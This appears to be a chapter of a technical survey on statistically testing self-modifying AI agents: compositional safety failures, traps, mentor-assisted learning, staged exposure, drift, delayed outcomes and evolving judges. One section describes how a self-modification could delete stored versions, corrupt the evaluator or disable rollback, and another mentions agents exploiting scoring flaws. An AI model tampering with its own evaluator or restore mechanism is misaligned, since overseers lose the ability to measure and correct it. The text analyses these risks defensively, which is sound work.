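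Testing changes separately also doesn't establish that they are safe together. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of updates to different parts of an agent, such as its memory and its tools, where each update was safe and useful by itself. Activating both updates caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs in a simulated banking environment, and in 19 of 1,243 pairs on a much broader benchmark. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together although every smaller combination was safe.

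In one illustration, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account that the group can use. Bob gains access to the account only when both updates are in place. A system that tests each candidate with all its earlier changes in place will catch such a failure if a trial happens to involve both updates, but may otherwise miss it. After 20 accepted changes, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to consider.

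### An environment with a trap

So far, we have assumed that the system can continue after a failure. A *trap* is a state from which the system can never again do as well as it could have before. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. In one version of the environment, a earns a reward of 1 each time, while b sends the learner to a state where it earns nothing forever. In the other version, the effects of a and b are swapped.

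The learner can't tell which version it is in before it acts. Suppose it takes action a first with probability q. It then falls into the trap with probability 1 − q in the first version and q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. Over T steps, the learner therefore has an expected regret of about T/2 or more in at least one version. No learner can make its average regret per task shrink towards zero in both versions as the horizon grows, which was possible in the earlier problems without traps.

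A self-modifying system usually has more information than this, because it has a working incumbent. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 70% of tasks, and a candidate would either succeed on 72% or destroy the system at its first trial. If the probability of destruction is π, trying the candidate is worthwhile on average only if 0.72 × (1 − π) is greater than 0.70, so π must be below about 2.8%. The length of the horizon doesn't matter, because the possible gain and loss both grow in proportion to it. A longer horizon justifies a longer test of an ordinary candidate, but not of this one, because the first trial carries all the risk.

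Small risks add up over a series of changes. If each change has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, a system that makes 100 of them has only a 37% chance of avoiding such harm.

### When a change damages the tests

A bad candidate normally does limited harm, because the system detects its lower scores and restores the incumbent. This requires a stored copy of the incumbent, an evaluator that measures performance correctly, and a mechanism that acts on the result. A self-modification might delete that copy, alter the evaluator so that it scores bad work highly, or disable the code that restores the incumbent.

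Such a change can be a trap even if the system keeps working. Suppose a candidate raises the success rate from 70% to 72% but breaks the evaluator, so the system can no longer detect improvements. If the system would otherwise have reached 90%, it loses 18 successes in every 100 tasks for as long as it runs. This fits Kosoy's definition, which counts a state as a trap if entering it forces regret to grow in proportion to time.

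An ordinary test can miss this damage because the candidate's immediate scores are good. If the candidate has altered the evaluator, later scores may even seem to rise. The tester has to check separately that the new version can still be measured and replaced. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a limited check of this kind by rejecting agents that can no longer edit code, which rules out one way the series of improvements could end. A more reliable precaution is to keep the evaluator, the stored versions and the restore mechanism where the system can't modify them.

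### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that in a dangerous world, a learner's goal of exploring carefully conflicts with its goal of doing as well as possible in the end.

Suppose an agent might face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This requirement is weak compared with low regret. An agent in a trap can meet it, because even the best policy does badly from there.

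The proof starts with a lemma that such an agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out a plan in one of these situations only five times and then never again. Its experience is equally consistent with another environment, where carrying out the plan a sixth time brings the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent would always be passing up the best possible future, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of attempts.

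Suppose the plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent carries it out. The chance of surviving k attempts is then at most (1 − ε)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows. The theorem is that any event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means roughly that the agent eventually loses every recognisable chance of causing the event. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer cause its own destruction. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time.

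The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. One of them uses Thompson sampling, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does for a much narrower problem.

For a real system, the result is less bleak than the paper's title suggests. The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, so it might come long after people have stopped using the system. Guard rails also count as incapacitation. If engineers put the restore mechanism beyond the system's reach, the system is incapacitated in the theorem's sense because it can't destroy the mechanism, but this may be exactly what the engineers wanted. The main lesson is that a designer shouldn't demand the best long-run performance in every conceivable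 environment.

A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward doesn't meet that demand and can decide to stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a familiar action always earns 0.5, while an unfamiliar one earns 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the unfamiliar action is worthwhile early on. After it has failed at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to stay with the familiar action. It may miss a great improvement, but its beliefs don't justify the risk. If those beliefs are wrong, it can also fall into a trap it considered unlikely.

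### Learning with a mentor

A learner can avoid some traps by asking someone who already knows how to behave safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study this approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent receives one input at a time and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, whose policy never changes. When the agent asks, it takes the mentor's action and learns from it. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the probabilities.

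The agent must be able to apply the mentor's advice to new cases, so Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, meaning that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot of the same kind is probably harmless too. Formally, using advice from input x′ at input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

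This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs, its regret can grow without limit and the probability of catastrophe can approach 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The agent can't ask about most sections, so it guesses and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake adds little danger because the sections are small, but there are so many mistakes that the total keeps growing.

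The positive theorem therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a sufficiently simple class. In one version, the class must have finite VC dimension and the input distribution can't concentrate too heavily on a few points. The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor, and it asks the mentor whenever an input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering. For two actions and inputs described by n numbers, regret relative to the mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic and other factors.

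The share of inputs the agent must ask the mentor about approaches zero, but possibly very slowly. If we ignore the other factors, an agent with 100,000 inputs would ask roughly 14,700 questions when one number describes each input and roughly 76,000 when ten numbers do. Describing a proposed code change would take far more than ten numbers, so the bound guarantees almost no independence from the mentor over a practical number of inputs. The agent also remains exposed to any catastrophe that the mentor would cause.

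In that model, the only danger from an agent's action is the immediate risk of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions change the agent's later situation, possibly forever. Its algorithm's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the horizon, again assuming that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states.

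Kosoy had earlier proved such a result for a finite list of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. Her agent can delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability ε, but may otherwise perform poorly. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still holds about the environment and the advisor, the advisor might take that action. It discards hypotheses that become very improbable, so it has a small risk of discarding the true one.

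Over an effective horizon of T steps, Kosoy's agent has regret of order T^(3/4) and delegates about T^(1/4) times, or roughly 18 times in 100,000 steps if we ignore constants. But with only ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 28 million steps, even if we set an unspecified constant in the theorem to 1. The true environment must also be among the hypotheses, and a self-modification could easily have an effect that nobody included in them.

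Cohen and colleagues do not require the finite list. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose the exploratory actions and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely needs help. The guarantee covers reward rather than safety itself, so Mentee still needs a mentor who won't explore recklessly.

They also point out that people with a veto may not stop every dangerous action. A mentor may never take some complicated and dangerous series of actions only because it wouldn't occur to them, and may fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. In self-modification, a human is more likely to approve or reject a machine's proposed change than to write the change, and approval from someone who doesn't understand the code isn't the safe demonstration that these theorems require.

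### Reversible changes and staged exposure

Another approach is to allow only changes that the system can undo. Cohen and colleagues list methods that restrict a learner to actions from which it can probably return to its current state. This seems easy for software, since storing the current version takes little effort and a separate program can restore it. If that program works and the new version can't interfere with it, a faulty change does harm only until someone detects the fault.

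Restoring the code doesn't undo what the code did, however. The old version can't recall a payment, recover a customer's deleted records or make a leaked password secret again. Before the first real trial, the tester must therefore judge the candidate's possible actions as well as the change to its code. Grinsztajn et al. describe a method that learns which steps are reversible from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, there is probably no way back from the second to the first. But the records show an irreversible step only if somebody has already taken it, perhaps in a simulator. Restricting the candidate to reversible steps also rules out beneficial permanent changes.

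*Staged exposure* starts a candidate on a small share of the tasks and increases that share as long as no disaster occurs. Suppose a candidate causes a disaster once in 1,000 tasks on average. If it handles 100,000 tasks before anyone reviews the results, it will cause about 100 disasters. If the tester instead starts with 100 tasks, doubles the running total at each stage and stops after any stage with a disaster, the candidate will cause about 1.4 disasters on average.

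Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that some designs could avoid placing extreme demands on software, and in 2011 they added that some systems could face looser requirements early in their use. They regard loosening the early requirements as a political decision about acceptable risk, because early users bear a risk that the evidence can't yet rule out.

Staging limits repeated disasters but doesn't prevent the first. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version that has completed n tasks without failure, with no other evidence of its reliability, has a 50% chance of failing during the next n. Smaller stages each carry less risk, but the system needs more of them, so the chance of reaching 100,000 tasks without a failure stays the same. If one failure can destroy the whole system, that failure may happen in the first stage.

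The tester can reduce this danger by limiting what each trial can damage. Suppose the candidate runs in a hundred isolated copies, each with a small spending limit and no access to the others. If a trap permanently disables one copy, the whole system loses only 1%, and it can count such losses and stop using the candidate. This protection disappears if the copies share a database, an evaluator or an archive of old versions that any one of them can corrupt.

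## When the environment changes during the test

Most of the calculations so far assume that each version's success rate stays the same while the test runs. In real use it can change, because customers start asking for different things, websites change their layout, or the company that supplies the underlying model updates it without notice. Rewards are *non-stationary* if their distribution changes over time. A test with 6,360 trials of each version may take weeks, and by the end its first results may come from conditions that no longer exist.

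### How far back to average

Suppose the tester wants to know a version's success rate today and averages its last W results. If the rate changes steadily by v per trial, the average describes the rate as it was about W/2 trials ago, so it is wrong by about vW/2. Chance adds an error with variance σ²/W. The mean squared error is therefore

σ²/W + v²W²/4

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest when

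W = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3)

which is about 1.26 × (σ/v)^(2/3). For a right-or-wrong score, σ is roughly 0.5. If the success rate changes by one percentage point every 1,000 tasks, v is 0.00001 and the best window is about 1,710 trials. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then 1.5 points. The exact length matters little, since any window from 1,000 to 2,700 trials keeps the error below 1.7 points. But no window gets it below 1.5, so the tester can barely distinguish a success rate of 72% from one of 70%, however long the test runs. If the rate were constant, 100,000 trials would reduce the error to 0.16 points.

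| Change in success rate per 1,000 tasks | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 370 trials | 3.2 points |
| 1 point | 1,710 trials | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 points | 7,940 trials | 0.7 points |
| 0.01 points | 36,800 trials | 0.3 points |

The smallest possible error is proportional to the cube root of v, the change per trial, so halving the error requires reducing v to one eighth. The tester can do this by running eight times as many trials per day. Extra trials that only make the test longer do not help.

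If the drift is steady, the tester can also fit a straight line to all the results and use the line's value at the end. This removes the lag, but the estimate has four times the variance of a simple average of the same trials. If the drift has recently changed direction, the line will be wrong.

### Regret when the best version changes

So far, regret has meant the successes lost by not using the single best version from the start. If different versions are best at different times, a system can match any single version and still have far fewer successes than it could by switching between them. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore measure regret against an imaginary system that always uses whichever version is best at that moment.

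They measure how much the environment changes by its *variation*. Between each task and the next, they take the largest change in any version's expected reward, and they add these up over all T tasks. If the total is at most V, the rewards may drift slowly, jump, or do both. For K versions, every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The proof uses an environment in which the system repeatedly has to search for the best version again. It divides the tasks into blocks of length B. In each block, one randomly chosen version has an expected reward of ½ + ε and the others have ½. If ε is about 1/√B, a block is too short to identify the better version reliably, so the system loses about εB = √B successes per block, or T/√B in total. Shorter blocks cause more loss but use more variation, because each of the T/B blocks can change the rewards by ε. Setting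 the total variation, about T/B^(3/2), equal to V gives B = (T/V)^(2/3). The loss is then about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which matches the theorem if we ignore K.

Besbes and colleagues also give a rule that matches this bound, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of K. The rule restarts after each block of trials, discarding all earlier results. The tester has to know V in advance to choose the block length.

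With 100,000 tasks and V = 1, the formula gives a loss of about 2,150 successes, ignoring constants, compared with 316 from the √T law for stable rewards. A drift of one point per 1,000 tasks produces exactly this much variation. If the drift continues at the same pace over longer horizons, V equals vT and the loss becomes

v^(1/3) × T

The regret now grows in proportion to the number of tasks, because what the system learned earlier goes out of date as fast as it learns. For v = 0.00001, the regret is about 2.2 successes per 100 tasks.

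This is a worst case, where the better version keeps changing. If both versions' success rates fall but one stays two points ahead, a suitable rule can still find the better version and keep using it.

### Abrupt changes

A smaller regret is possible if the rewards are constant except for L sudden changes. Each stable stretch has about T/L tasks and a regret of about √(T/L), so the total regret over all the stretches is about √(LT). *Sliding-window UCB* comes close to this rate by applying the upper confidence bound rule to only the most recent results. A related method, discounted UCB, keeps all the results but gives old ones less weight.

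*On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) proves that if the number of changes grows like T^ν, with ν below 1, the regret of one sliding-window method grows no faster than T^((1+ν)/2) × ln T, so the loss per task still shrinks towards zero. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) applies sliding windows and discounting to a platform that pays its users to try options that look worse than the current favourite. Users choose an inferior option at most about √(LT ln T) times with a sliding window, and about √(LT) × ln T times with discounting.

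The rules with the lowest regret in a stable world try the weaker version less and less often, so if that version becomes the better one, the system may not notice for a long time. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any rule with logarithmic regret under stable conditions can have regret of order T/ln T, which is nearly proportional to T, when conditions change abruptly. A rule that tests and then commits permanently is even more vulnerable to such changes because it never tries the other version again.

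A fixed window makes the system relearn what it already knew. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth of regret, even if conditions change at most once. A rough calculation suggests why. With a window of W tasks, relearning can lose about √W successes per window, or T/√W over T tasks, and a single change can mislead the system for about W tasks. For 100,000 tasks, the two losses are equal at about 2,150 each, far more than √T, which is about 316.

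The best window also depends on L, which the tester rarely knows. Later algorithms reach nearly the same rates without being given V or L. They test for changes as they run and restart when they detect one.

### Running both versions at the same time

A test that tries one version after the other is very sensitive to drift. Suppose the incumbent handles 6,360 tasks and the candidate handles the next 6,360, while the tasks get steadily harder, lowering both versions' success rates by one point per 1,000 tasks. The drift lowers the candidate's average success rate by 6.4 points relative to the incumbent's, so a true gain of two points looks like a loss of 4.4. If the tasks get easier at the same rate, a candidate no better than the incumbent will appear to be 6.4 points better.

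Assigning each task to a version at random removes this bias, because both versions then get the same mixture of early and late tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks also works. If switching versions is too slow for random assignment, as on a factory line, the tester can use four equal blocks in the order incumbent, candidate, candidate, incumbent. Both versions are then tested at the same average time, so a steady drift cancels out.

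A concurrent test doesn't help if the gain itself changes, because the test measures the average gain over the whole period, not the gain at the end. Suppose the candidate starts five points ahead, because it suits the tasks that are common at first, and falls steadily to one point behind over 1,540 pairs. Its average gain is two points, so it passes about four times in five, even though it is the worse version by the end of the test.

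The window formula also applies to the gain. If the gain drifts by one point per 1,000 tasks and the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the best window is about 1,260 pairs, with a typical error of 1.1 points. The test in the running example is already longer than that window.

When conditions change, the betting test still limits false acceptances to 5% for a candidate that is never better than the incumbent during the test. But a candidate that was better for a while can legitimately pass even after its advantage has gone, because wealth from that period still counts. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that an accepted candidate is better now.

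To check whether an adopted candidate stays better, the tester can keep giving the old version a small share of tasks. If that share is 5% and the candidate's success rate is two percentage points higher, this loses about 100 successes in 100,000 tasks. But a small share makes the comparison slow. If the candidate became two points worse than the old version, the usual test would need about 68,000 tasks to detect this with 80% power, compared with 12,700 if the tasks were split equally.

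### When the modification changes the environment

Some changes in the environment happen only because the system adopts the candidate. Suppose a new spam filter catches 72% of spam and the old one catches 70%. In a trial on 1% of mailboxes, spammers have little reason to respond. Once every mailbox has the new filter, they rewrite their messages to get past it, and the gain may disappear. A concurrent test can't detect this, however many messages it includes, because it measures the gain while most mailboxes still use the old filter.

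Two versions that share an environment can also affect each other's results. If the candidate version of a support agent clears its part of a shared queue faster, customers assigned to the other version wait less too. Both versions' scores improve, so the comparison underestimates the candidate's gain.

A tester who knows that adoption can reduce the gain by at most s can require evidence that the measured gain is greater than s. The sample-size formula then uses Δ − s instead of Δ. In the running example, allowing for a one-point loss raises the number of pairs from 1,540 to about 6,160. For a two-point loss, no number of pairs is enough.

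Estimating s is hard because a small trial doesn't trigger the full response, and past changes are only a rough guide to a new kind of change. Staged exposure can help. If the candidate's lead shrinks as its share of tasks rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, adoption may be changing the environment. But the tester still has to judge what will happen at 100%, and slow responses may not appear until later. An acceptance rule that subtracts an allowance is therefore only as reliable as the limit chosen for s.

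### Approving updates when no version is safe

The error-budget rules that Feng, Emerson and Simon proposed to prevent bio-creep in diagnostic software assumed that all patient data came from the same distribution. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops this assumption. The patient population may change, including in response to the software, for example as doctors come to trust or distrust it.

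If conditions can change, keeping the incumbent is no longer a safe default, because its performance may decline too. Feng therefore gives the software a third option of making no prediction and passing the case to a human expert or ordering more tests. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty δ, measured on the same scale as the loss from wrong predictions. Because δ doesn't depend on the data, it provides a reference point that stays the same when conditions change.

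At each step, the developer proposes a new model, and the approval system checks all the models on a batch of recent cases whose correct answers are known. The system doesn't commit to one approval rule. It runs several, from one that approves every update at once to one that always abstains. All the rules start with equal weight, and after each batch the system multiplies each rule's weight by

exp(−λ × the rule's average loss on the batch)

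and rescales the weights to add up to one. Rules that have done badly lose influence, and a larger λ makes this happen faster. The software in use is a weighted mixture of the models that the rules have approved, and it abstains some of the time.

The theorem assumes that no model's expected loss can suddenly rise far above its recent average. Feng uses this limit to choose λ so that the expected average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin, even if the developer proposes bad models and the environment changes in the most harmful way the limit allows. The guarantee covers only the average over the whole period, so it doesn't limit the probability of approving a bad update or prevent a bad month. In the simulations the margin was 0.6 × δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 60% higher than that of always abstaining.

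The simulations had 50 steps with 75 cases each. Approving updates by repeated t-tests (standard tests of a difference between averages) worked well when the data were stable, but badly when the data shifted with each approval, immediately making the new model worse than abstaining. *MarkovHedge*, a rule designed for hostile environments, did well with these shifts but badly with stable data. The learning method with 12 candidate rules was the only one to match or beat the best fixed rule in all four settings.

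On real data, the learning method helped less. The first dataset covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients over about ten years, and the task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose gradually from 0.08 to 0.10, the loss assigned to abstaining. Approving a retrained model every quarter without testing it gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while repeated t-tests and the learning method both reached about 0.08. In the second dataset, the task was to predict the star rating of a Yelp review from its text. The average error of an unchanged model rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars in about a decade. Repeated t-tests did best, and the learning method did almost as well.

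The drift in both datasets was gradual, so it caused little trouble for simple rules. The hospital data may also understate the real drift, because each patient's dates in the published records are shifted at random within a year. The argument for the learning method is that it protects against sudden or hostile changes, and the evidence for this comes from simulations with shifts designed to defeat the t-test.

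Self-modifying systems could use the same approach when they can refuse a task or pass it to a person at a known penalty. Feng points out that without the option to abstain, none of the approval rules in the study is guaranteed to be safe when the data shift. The method also needs the correct answers for each batch before it updates the weights, so it can't be used if outcomes arrive late.

### When the measure of success changes

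Sometimes the tasks stay the same but the tester changes how to score them, perhaps because a benchmark has become too easy or agents have learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring. Tasks such as writing a scientific paper have no automatic test, so another AI model has to judge the results, and a better judge may become available during the search. Scores from the old and new judges measure different things, so averaging them would be like averaging results from before and after an abrupt change.

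*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges evolve together with the agents they judge. The system extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and divides it into *epochs*. Within an epoch, one judge stays frozen and scores every agent. The system also creates new judges during the epoch and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs graded by human experts.

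At the end of an epoch, the system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the Beta distribution for their results. A new judge that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 53%, so it wouldn't replace one that is right on 75 of 100, which gets about 67%. If a new judge wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old one but keeps the others, such as results from automatic code tests. Old agents get new scores only when the search returns to them.

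Changing judges too often would waste much of the budget on rescoring. If the system runs 1,000 evaluations with a checkpoint after every ten, it might have to rescore up to 50,500 results in total. If the intervals between checkpoints keep doubling, the total is at most 2,000.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's theorem assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task doesn't change. The erasure makes this true again within each epoch, so the theorem applies there if its other assumptions hold. It doesn't carry over from one epoch to the next, so the agents from the last epoch aren't guaranteed to be better than those from the first by either judge's standard.

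The judges have a stronger guarantee because the examples used to compare them can stay the same. If the system tests every judge on all N examples and adopts a new one only when it scores higher, each replacement raises the score by at least 1/N, so there can be at most N replacements. If each accuracy estimate can be off by up to η, a new judge can be up to 2η less accurate than the old one. The guarantee covers only accuracy on those examples. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased examples let the judges drift, and that good ones limit the judges to what the examples can measure.

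In some experiments, the system also tests new judges on work that the previous judge accepted, and rewards them for rejecting it. This corrected a bias toward AI-written papers, which a reviewer from a search with a fixed measure of success accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The reviewer that evolved under the extra test accepted both at similar rates. But this test changes from epoch to epoch, so the guarantee needs a further allowance for how much judges' scores could shift.

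The gains in coding are uncertain. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the new method's best agent solved 82.1% of the test tasks, while the best agent from a search without evolving judges solved 75.0%. All the scores for these two agents are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had 28 tasks and the new method's agent solved two more. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of at most four tasks, because the whole benchmark has 225 tasks.

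The evolving judge also can't explain much of the DeepSWE lead. It was a code reviewer whose verdicts counted towards each agent's score alongside the benchmark's own tests. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 80% of failing patches (proposed code changes), so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a patch worked. The last reviewer accepted 21% of failing patches but only 35% of working ones, and the search had produced the winning agent before this reviewer took over. The lead may have come from improvements to code that the agents and reviewers shared, or from chance.

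The results for writing papers are clearer. At a similar search cost, four automated reviewers accepted on average 38.8% of the papers by the agent that evolved with its judges, compared with 21.8% of those by the agent from the other search. Without the one reviewer that came from the new method, the figures are 42.0% and 25.7%. No human expert read the papers, so the result shows only that the agent became better at satisfying automated reviewers, including some that hadn't guided its search.

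On mathematical proofs, the new and older methods both averaged 3.73 out of 7 when the new method's search cost less than twice as much as the older method's. When its search cost about four times as much, the new method averaged 4.33. A system designed by people scored 4.07, but the standard errors were about 0.4, so the test can't show whether that system or the new method is better.

Iacob and colleagues also changed the tasks instead of the judge. Their agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and in some searches an obstacle in the robot's path grew larger over time. The final test was whether the same agents could design rewards that taught the robot to jump. All five searches with the growing obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five searches with unchanging tasks. This is weak evidence because each search is one trial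 of the method, which makes only ten trials. Even if the growing obstacle made no difference, two failures among ten searches would both fall in the group with unchanging tasks about 22% of the time.

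## When results arrive late

When a support agent closes a complaint, it may take a month to find out whether the customer's problem has come back. Running more trials reduces random error but doesn't shorten the wait for each outcome.

Suppose every outcome takes 30 days to arrive and each change builds on the last accepted version, so the system has to test changes one after another. It can then make at most about twelve decisions a year. With enough customers, it could start all 12,720 trials of the running example (6,360 of each version) on the same day, but it would still wait 30 days for the results.

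If one candidate in twenty is a real improvement and the test has 80% power, twelve decisions a year produce about one real improvement every two years. Testing 25 candidates at once against the same incumbent would produce about one a month. Large online platforms run many tests at once. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a workshop with 26 experts, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If each experiment lasts two weeks, a platform has nearly 400 under way at any time. But a change that builds on another still has to wait for the first one's result, so at most twelve such changes can be made in sequence each year.

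Delay also removes most of the benefit of stopping a test early. At 100 pairs a day, the system would start all 1,540 pairs of the fixed-length test within 16 days, two weeks before the first result arrived. Wald's test needs only 950 pairs on average, but the system would already have started more than that. It could avoid the extra trials by starting fewer and waiting for their results, but each decision would then take even longer.

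### What waiting adds to regret

While the system waits for results, it still has to choose a version for each new task. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of the delay on regret depends on whether the rewards are stable or chosen by an opponent.

In the stable case, the delay only adds a fixed amount:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i × E[G_i]

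Here G_i is the largest number of results from version i that are outstanding at any one time. The proof uses an ordinary bandit rule and a separate queue of results for each version. When the rule selects a version, the system takes a result from that version's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps using that version until a result arrives. Extra results stay in the queue and remain just as useful, because the success rates don't change.

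Suppose the system in the running example handles 1,000 tasks a day and each result takes 30 days to arrive. At any time, it is then waiting for about 30,000 results. If it splits its tasks equally between the two versions while it waits, it loses about 300 successes, on top of the 123 that the best fixed-length test loses over 100,000 tasks. A system that handles ten tasks a day would lose about three successes to the same delay.

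An opponent who chooses the rewards can make old results useless by changing which version is better. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running many copies of a bandit rule, each waiting for its own result before it acts again. With G results outstanding, the system needs G + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only a small share of the tasks. If each copy's regret grows with the square root of its number of tasks, total regret is √(G + 1) times what it would be without delay.

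Joulani and colleagues couldn't prove that this multiplication is unavoidable in bandit problems. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) cites a later near-optimal bound for K versions and a fixed delay of d tasks. The bound grows like √(T(K + d)). For two versions and 100,000 tasks, ignoring constants, it is about 450 lost successes without delay, 10,000 with a delay of one day and 55,000 with a delay of 30 days. The last figure is more than half of all the tasks, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

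Some results never arrive, because a customer moves away or a log file disappears. The average delay is then infinite, but Lancewicki and colleagues show that in a stable world the average doesn't matter. For any fraction q of results, their bound is of order

(regret without delay)/q + d(q)

where d(q) is the time by which a fraction q of the results have arrived. If half arrive within ten days and the rest never do, the bound is about twice the ordinary regret plus ten days' worth of tasks, up to constant factors. They get this bound from a form of successive elimination, which divides the tasks equally among the surviving versions. The usual upper confidence bound rule can do much worse with many versions, because it sends every task to the version that currently looks best and may not find out that it was wrong until d tasks later. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026)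 extends the additive result to problems where each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of n known features. The addition is the largest average delay of any option, however many features there are.

These bounds require the delay to be unrelated to the score, but failures often become known earlier than successes. Suppose a customer whose problem returns complains within a week, but the system counts a success only after 30 days without a complaint. After ten days, every known result is a failure. If the candidate's failures also become known faster than the incumbent's, the candidate will look worse even if it fails less often.

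Lancewicki and colleagues show that the system then has to wait for nearly all the results, rather than half. Their bound depends on the time by which a fraction 1 − Δ/4 of the results have arrived, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best version and another. For a gap of two percentage points, that fraction is 99.5%. If every outcome is known within 30 days, a simple precaution is to compare only tasks that started at least 30 days ago.

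### Longer tasks

A long task can need fewer trials than a short one if the system can score each step. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, such as the messages in a negotiation or the repairs in a day's work, and the candidate succeeds on 72% of steps against the incumbent's 70%. If the system scores every step, each episode gives 50 observations. If those observations are independent, the required number of episodes falls from 6,360 to about 127 for each version.

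Steps in the same episode usually have something in common, such as a difficult customer. With a correlation of 0.1 between steps, the design effect is 5.9 and the test needs about 750 episodes. Longer episodes reduce the number needed, but never below 636.

If only the final outcome of each episode counts, and the candidate raises the success rate from 70% to 72%, the test needs 6,360 episodes of each version, no matter how long the episodes are.

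| Where the two-point gain appears | Episodes of each version | Steps of each version |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, with independent scores | 127 | 6,360 |
| At every step, with a correlation of 0.1 | 750 | 37,500 |
| Only in the final outcome | 6,360 | 318,000 |

Scores for single steps also arrive during the episode, so the system doesn't have to wait for its end.

However, small gains at each step can add up to a large one at the end. Suppose an episode succeeds only if all 50 steps do, and a candidate raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.1%. The success rate per episode then rises from 60.5% to 63.6%. A test based on final outcomes needs about 2,960 episodes of each version, while one that scores all 50 steps independently needs about 2,330. Scoring each step saves only about a fifth of the episodes because the final outcome already combines the effects of all the steps.

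### Using an early measurement

To avoid a long wait, the tester can use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome. For instance, cancer researchers may measure tumour size to help judge whether a drug prolongs life.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build on a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. The *Prentice criterion* requires that, once we know the surrogate and the background facts about a case, knowing which version handled it tells us nothing more about the final outcome. So the change has to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A single measurement rarely satisfies this condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several into a *surrogate index*:

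index = E[final outcome | early measurements, background facts]

The tester estimates this formula from old records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcomes. They then run a short trial of the two versions, calculate the index for each case and compare the averages. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the gain in the final outcome if the trial assigns versions fairly, the early measurements meet the Prentice criterion, and the same early measurements predict the same outcomes in the old records as in the trial.

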